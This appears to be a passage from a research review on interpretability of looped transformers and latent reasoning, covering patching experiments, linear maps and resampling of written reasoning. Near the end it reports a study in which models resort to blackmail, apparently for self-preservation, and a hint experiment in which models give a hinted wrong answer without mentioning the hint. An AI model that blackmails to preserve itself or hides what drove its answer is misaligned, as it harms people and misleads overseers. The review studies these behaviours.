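In three of the four models tested, overwriting an already correct value on one pass made that position's final answer wrong at least 95% of the time. In the fourth, this happened only 2% of the time, because the model restored the value within a pass. The two-node loop erased a one-off patch in the same way. Someone who patched only one pass of the fourth model could conclude that the stored value hardly mattered.

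### The same layers with different jobs

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* measured how fast a loop works but not what determines the operation it performs on a given pass. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studied that question using walks on a ten-node graph. Each node has one arrow leading out and one leading in. The prompt lists the arrows, a starting node and a number of steps, and the model must name the node where the walk ends. For example, if the arrows form a ring from 0 to 9, eight steps from node 0 lead to node 8. The models applied a two-layer block six or eight times, and training rewarded only the final answer.

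Wu and colleagues applied the output layer after every pass to see how far the prediction had advanced. In some models it moved one node per pass, while in others it moved two nodes per pass and then stayed at the answer. In one six-pass model, it moved 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 nodes on the last five passes. These figures describe the most common prediction over many graphs, and a model could be doing computation that the output layer does not reveal.

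To find out whether the incoming state selects the operation, the researchers froze the block, F, and trained a linear map, J, to adjust the state before one extra pass:

new state = F(J(old state))

J processes each token separately, so only F can look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers trained one map to advance the answer by one node and another to advance it by two. On new graphs, the one-step map raised one-step accuracy from 48.2% to 99.6%, and the two-step map reached 98.2% two-step accuracy. F had the same weights in both cases.

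Wu and colleagues next tested whether J works by changing which positions the attention heads attend to. They ran the model with and without J on the same prompt, then copied the attention patterns from the run with J into the run without it, leaving the values unchanged. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. The attention patterns therefore account for part of J's effect, but not all of it.

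Swapping patterns between the one-step and two-step runs also changed the operation. With patterns from the two-step run, the one-step run gave the two-step answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. Putting the one-step patterns into the two-step run raised its rate of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

The result was even clearer in a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on stories in which people pass a letter to one another, then trained a map to apply before the second, third and fourth passes. On 256 questions that required eight transfers, the model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads on the fourth pass from the run with the map into the run without it gave 248 correct answers. Copying patterns from the wrong pass, or only the values, gave none.

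One set of weights can therefore play different causal roles on different passes. A circuit for a looped model has to specify the pass as well as the head, and a score averaged over passes may mix several roles.

This does not necessarily conflict with Blayney and colleagues' finding that Ouro's attention patterns repeat from pass to pass. They averaged over all heads, and a few heads can attend to a different word and change the answer without much effect on that average. They also studied a smaller Ouro model without this fine-tuning.

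A trained map shows what the block can do, which may differ from what it normally does. The training could have found unnatural states that happen to give the desired answer, as could the searches for effective patching directions in ordinary transformers. Wu and colleagues also chose graph models whose predictions already advanced at both speeds.

Another experiment suggests that the maps mostly use operations the block has already learned. The researchers trained five pairs of models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, and the other also had to predict the next node on every pass. With new maps, the models trained to predict each next node scored 100% on one-step moves but only 13.2% on two-step moves. The models trained only on the final answer scored 66.5% and 50.5%.

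The maps also became less accurate with repeated use. Applying the one-step map twice gave the right node 93.6% of the time, and applying it three times gave the right node 56.3% of the time. After eight applications, accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten nodes.

### Several steps in one pass

Even a separate node for each pass can be too coarse. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that applies four layers six times. The model must follow a chain of relations from one entity to another, using facts stored in its weights. The prompt gives the starting entity and the relations but none of the entities in between.

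The researchers trained linear classifiers to decode these intermediate entities from the model's states. In chains of ten relations, they found the last entity the classifiers could decode before a given pass. At that entity's position, they replaced only the part of the state that distinguishes one entity from another with the corresponding part from a chain that had a different start but the same remaining relations.

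After one more pass, the next two entities matched the new chain in 81% to 98% of cases. The third matched in 31% to 71%, and the fourth was hardly affected. A single pass can therefore carry an effect through two or three steps of the chain. A graph with one node per pass would show those steps as a single arrow, so tracing them requires a separate node for each of the four layers in each pass.

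The patches also changed the final answer to the new chain's answer in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the pass. Patching random directions before the first pass did the same 51% of the time, so the entity patch's result there is weak evidence about entities. On later passes, the entity patch produced the new chain's answer 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points more often than the random patch. When the patch came from a chain that had reached the same entity through different relations, the answer stayed the same more than 99.5% of the time, so the patched part appears to carry the entity and little about how the model found it.

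Massoli and colleagues found that training also affects the pass on which information appears. They trained eight-pass models on invented biographies and measured how many passes it took for the facts to become readable. The facts were close to their most readable after about four passes with 20,000 people and after nearly seven with 100,000. When training required an answer after every pass, with a separate output step for each, the facts were readable after the first. The pass on which a path becomes active can therefore depend on the training method as much as on the task.

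### Information that later passes cannot use

A correct value can be present in the state and still have no effect. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two kinds of looped transformer to follow chains of relations and found that they used different algorithms. The first received the input again on every pass, kept the current entity at one fixed position and applied the next relation to it. The second received the input only once and stored each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so the computation moved along the prompt.

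In the second kind, the researchers copied an entity's representation to a later position and measured how strongly the model then predicted the next entity. A newly computed representation gave a score of 0.65. After more passes, the same entity was still decodable 96.9% of the time, but the score fell to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector to the old representation, estimated from the difference between new and old representations, raised the score to 0.698. Subtracting that vector from a new representation lowered it to 0.031.

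The first kind of model similarly distinguished relations it had not yet used from those it had. When the researchers replaced an unused relation's state with its state from two passes later, the model took the correct step only 9.4% of the time. Adding the appropriate vector restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

These results affect how to choose a replacement value. If patching in a state from the wrong pass has no effect, the reason may be that the state was too old, not that the path is unimportant. Being able to decode a value is also poor evidence that a later pass uses it.

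Conversely, Liang and colleagues found models that answered correctly on chains longer than those in training even though many of the intermediate values were hard to decode. This was more common on tasks where different intermediate values could lead to the same answer, so the model did not need to distinguish them.

### Overwriting latent thoughts

Coconut is a latent-reasoning model that uses its final hidden state as the next input. CODI also feeds back hidden states, but it is trained to make some of them resemble those of a model that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on three language models, with six latent steps before each answer.

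Researchers set one latent vector to zero, let all the later steps recompute, and counted how often the answer changed. On school maths problems, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. The effect often peaked at the middle steps, and stronger models changed their answers less. The count includes wrong answers that became right, so it measures sensitivity to the change rather than lost accuracy.

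To draw a graph of influence, Li and colleagues zeroed step t and stopped the model at a later step s. They then supplied the correct answer token by token and recorded the model's probabilities for each token:

influence of t on s = average KL divergence between the probabilities with and without step t zeroed

In the graphs for models that wrote out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps, so the graphs were close to a chain. In the graphs for latent reasoning, much more of the influence skipped steps. Coconut often had a strong arrow from an early step straight to the last one.

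The measure includes every route from t to s, so the arrows do not show that information bypassed the steps in between. It also detects only changes in the final answer. Suppose three steps form a strict chain and no answer is available until step 3. Zeroing step 1 may then have no visible effect at step 2 but a large effect at step 3. The graph would show an arrow from step 1 to step 3, although all the information went through step 2. To find a direct route, a researcher would have to zero step 1 while holding step 2 at its original value, as in path patching.

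The drawings also keep only the strongest arrow from each step, so they cannot show when a step has two important routes. The 60% figure avoids this problem because it comes from the full set of scores. But the two kinds of reasoning are not fully comparable, because a latent vector is itself the next input, whereas in written reasoning the next input is a word.

Zero may also be a value the model never encounters there. Li and colleagues tried five other replacements, including averages and random noise, and the flip rates followed a similar pattern across steps in the two examples they show. This supports the result about which steps matter, but they did not make the same comparison for the influence graph.

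The conclusion can also depend on the readout method. In one comparison, a model gave different answers to the same yes-or-no questions on different attempts. Supplying each answer and comparing their probabilities suggested that the model had settled on one early, but classifiers trained on the latent vectors showed substantial support for both until the last step.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, removed the vectors altogether, which changed only 10.7% of answers. When they kept just the first vector, 8.7% changed. Most answers therefore did not depend on the latent thoughts. Removing every vector had no more effect than zeroing a single one did in some of Li and colleagues' models. This may mean that a zero vector disrupts a model more than a missing one does, but the two studies used different models.

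Chang and colleagues also inserted the whole latent sequence from one problem into another. This changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. But they describe the latent sequences as transferable plans, because the changes in probability favoured the other problem's answer more often than with written reasoning (48.3% compared with 30.0%). With so few changed answers, this is weak evidence that the sequences contain a plan. Small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed up to 24.1% of answers.

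### When the path runs through sampled words

A model that writes out its reasoning also feeds its output back as input, but it usually chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it computes. The path from an early sentence to the answer then passes through many random choices, so running the model twice from the same point can give different texts and different answers.

Suppose that 60% of continuations end in "yes" if we keep a sentence and 45% do if we replace it. If we compare one continuation of each kind, the answers will differ 51% of the time. In about a third of those cases, the sentence will seem to have made "no" more likely. If the sentence had no effect and both figures were 60%, the answers would still differ 48% of the time. The effect is therefore a difference between two distributions, which we have to estimate from many continuations. With 100 of each kind,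 the 15-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points.

Fixing the random seed makes the two runs repeatable but doesn't give the sentence a single true effect. Sampling programs with the same probabilities can turn random numbers into words in different ways, which would change how the texts are paired.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to compare how much different kinds of sentences influenced the answer in two reasoning models. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that contained a calculation or a recalled fact.

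In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a scenario in which a model may resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve itself. They collected 20 texts from this scenario from each of four models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. The model often wrote a removed idea again later, much as a backup head replaces a disabled one, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts.

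Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences that contained plans for blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations. The small effect of removing them supports this, but the larger effect of removing plans is harder to interpret because the measure includes only continuations in which the removed idea never returns. A text that never mentions blackmail again is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the removed sentence contributed.

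The choice of replacement matters here as it does for activations. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had close to zero effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also used text as a mediator. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a text that ended in the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the text, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

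This experiment measures the hint's pure indirect effect through the written text. To test whether the hint and the text interact, researchers would also need to run the opposite combination, a hinted question with text from an unhinted run.
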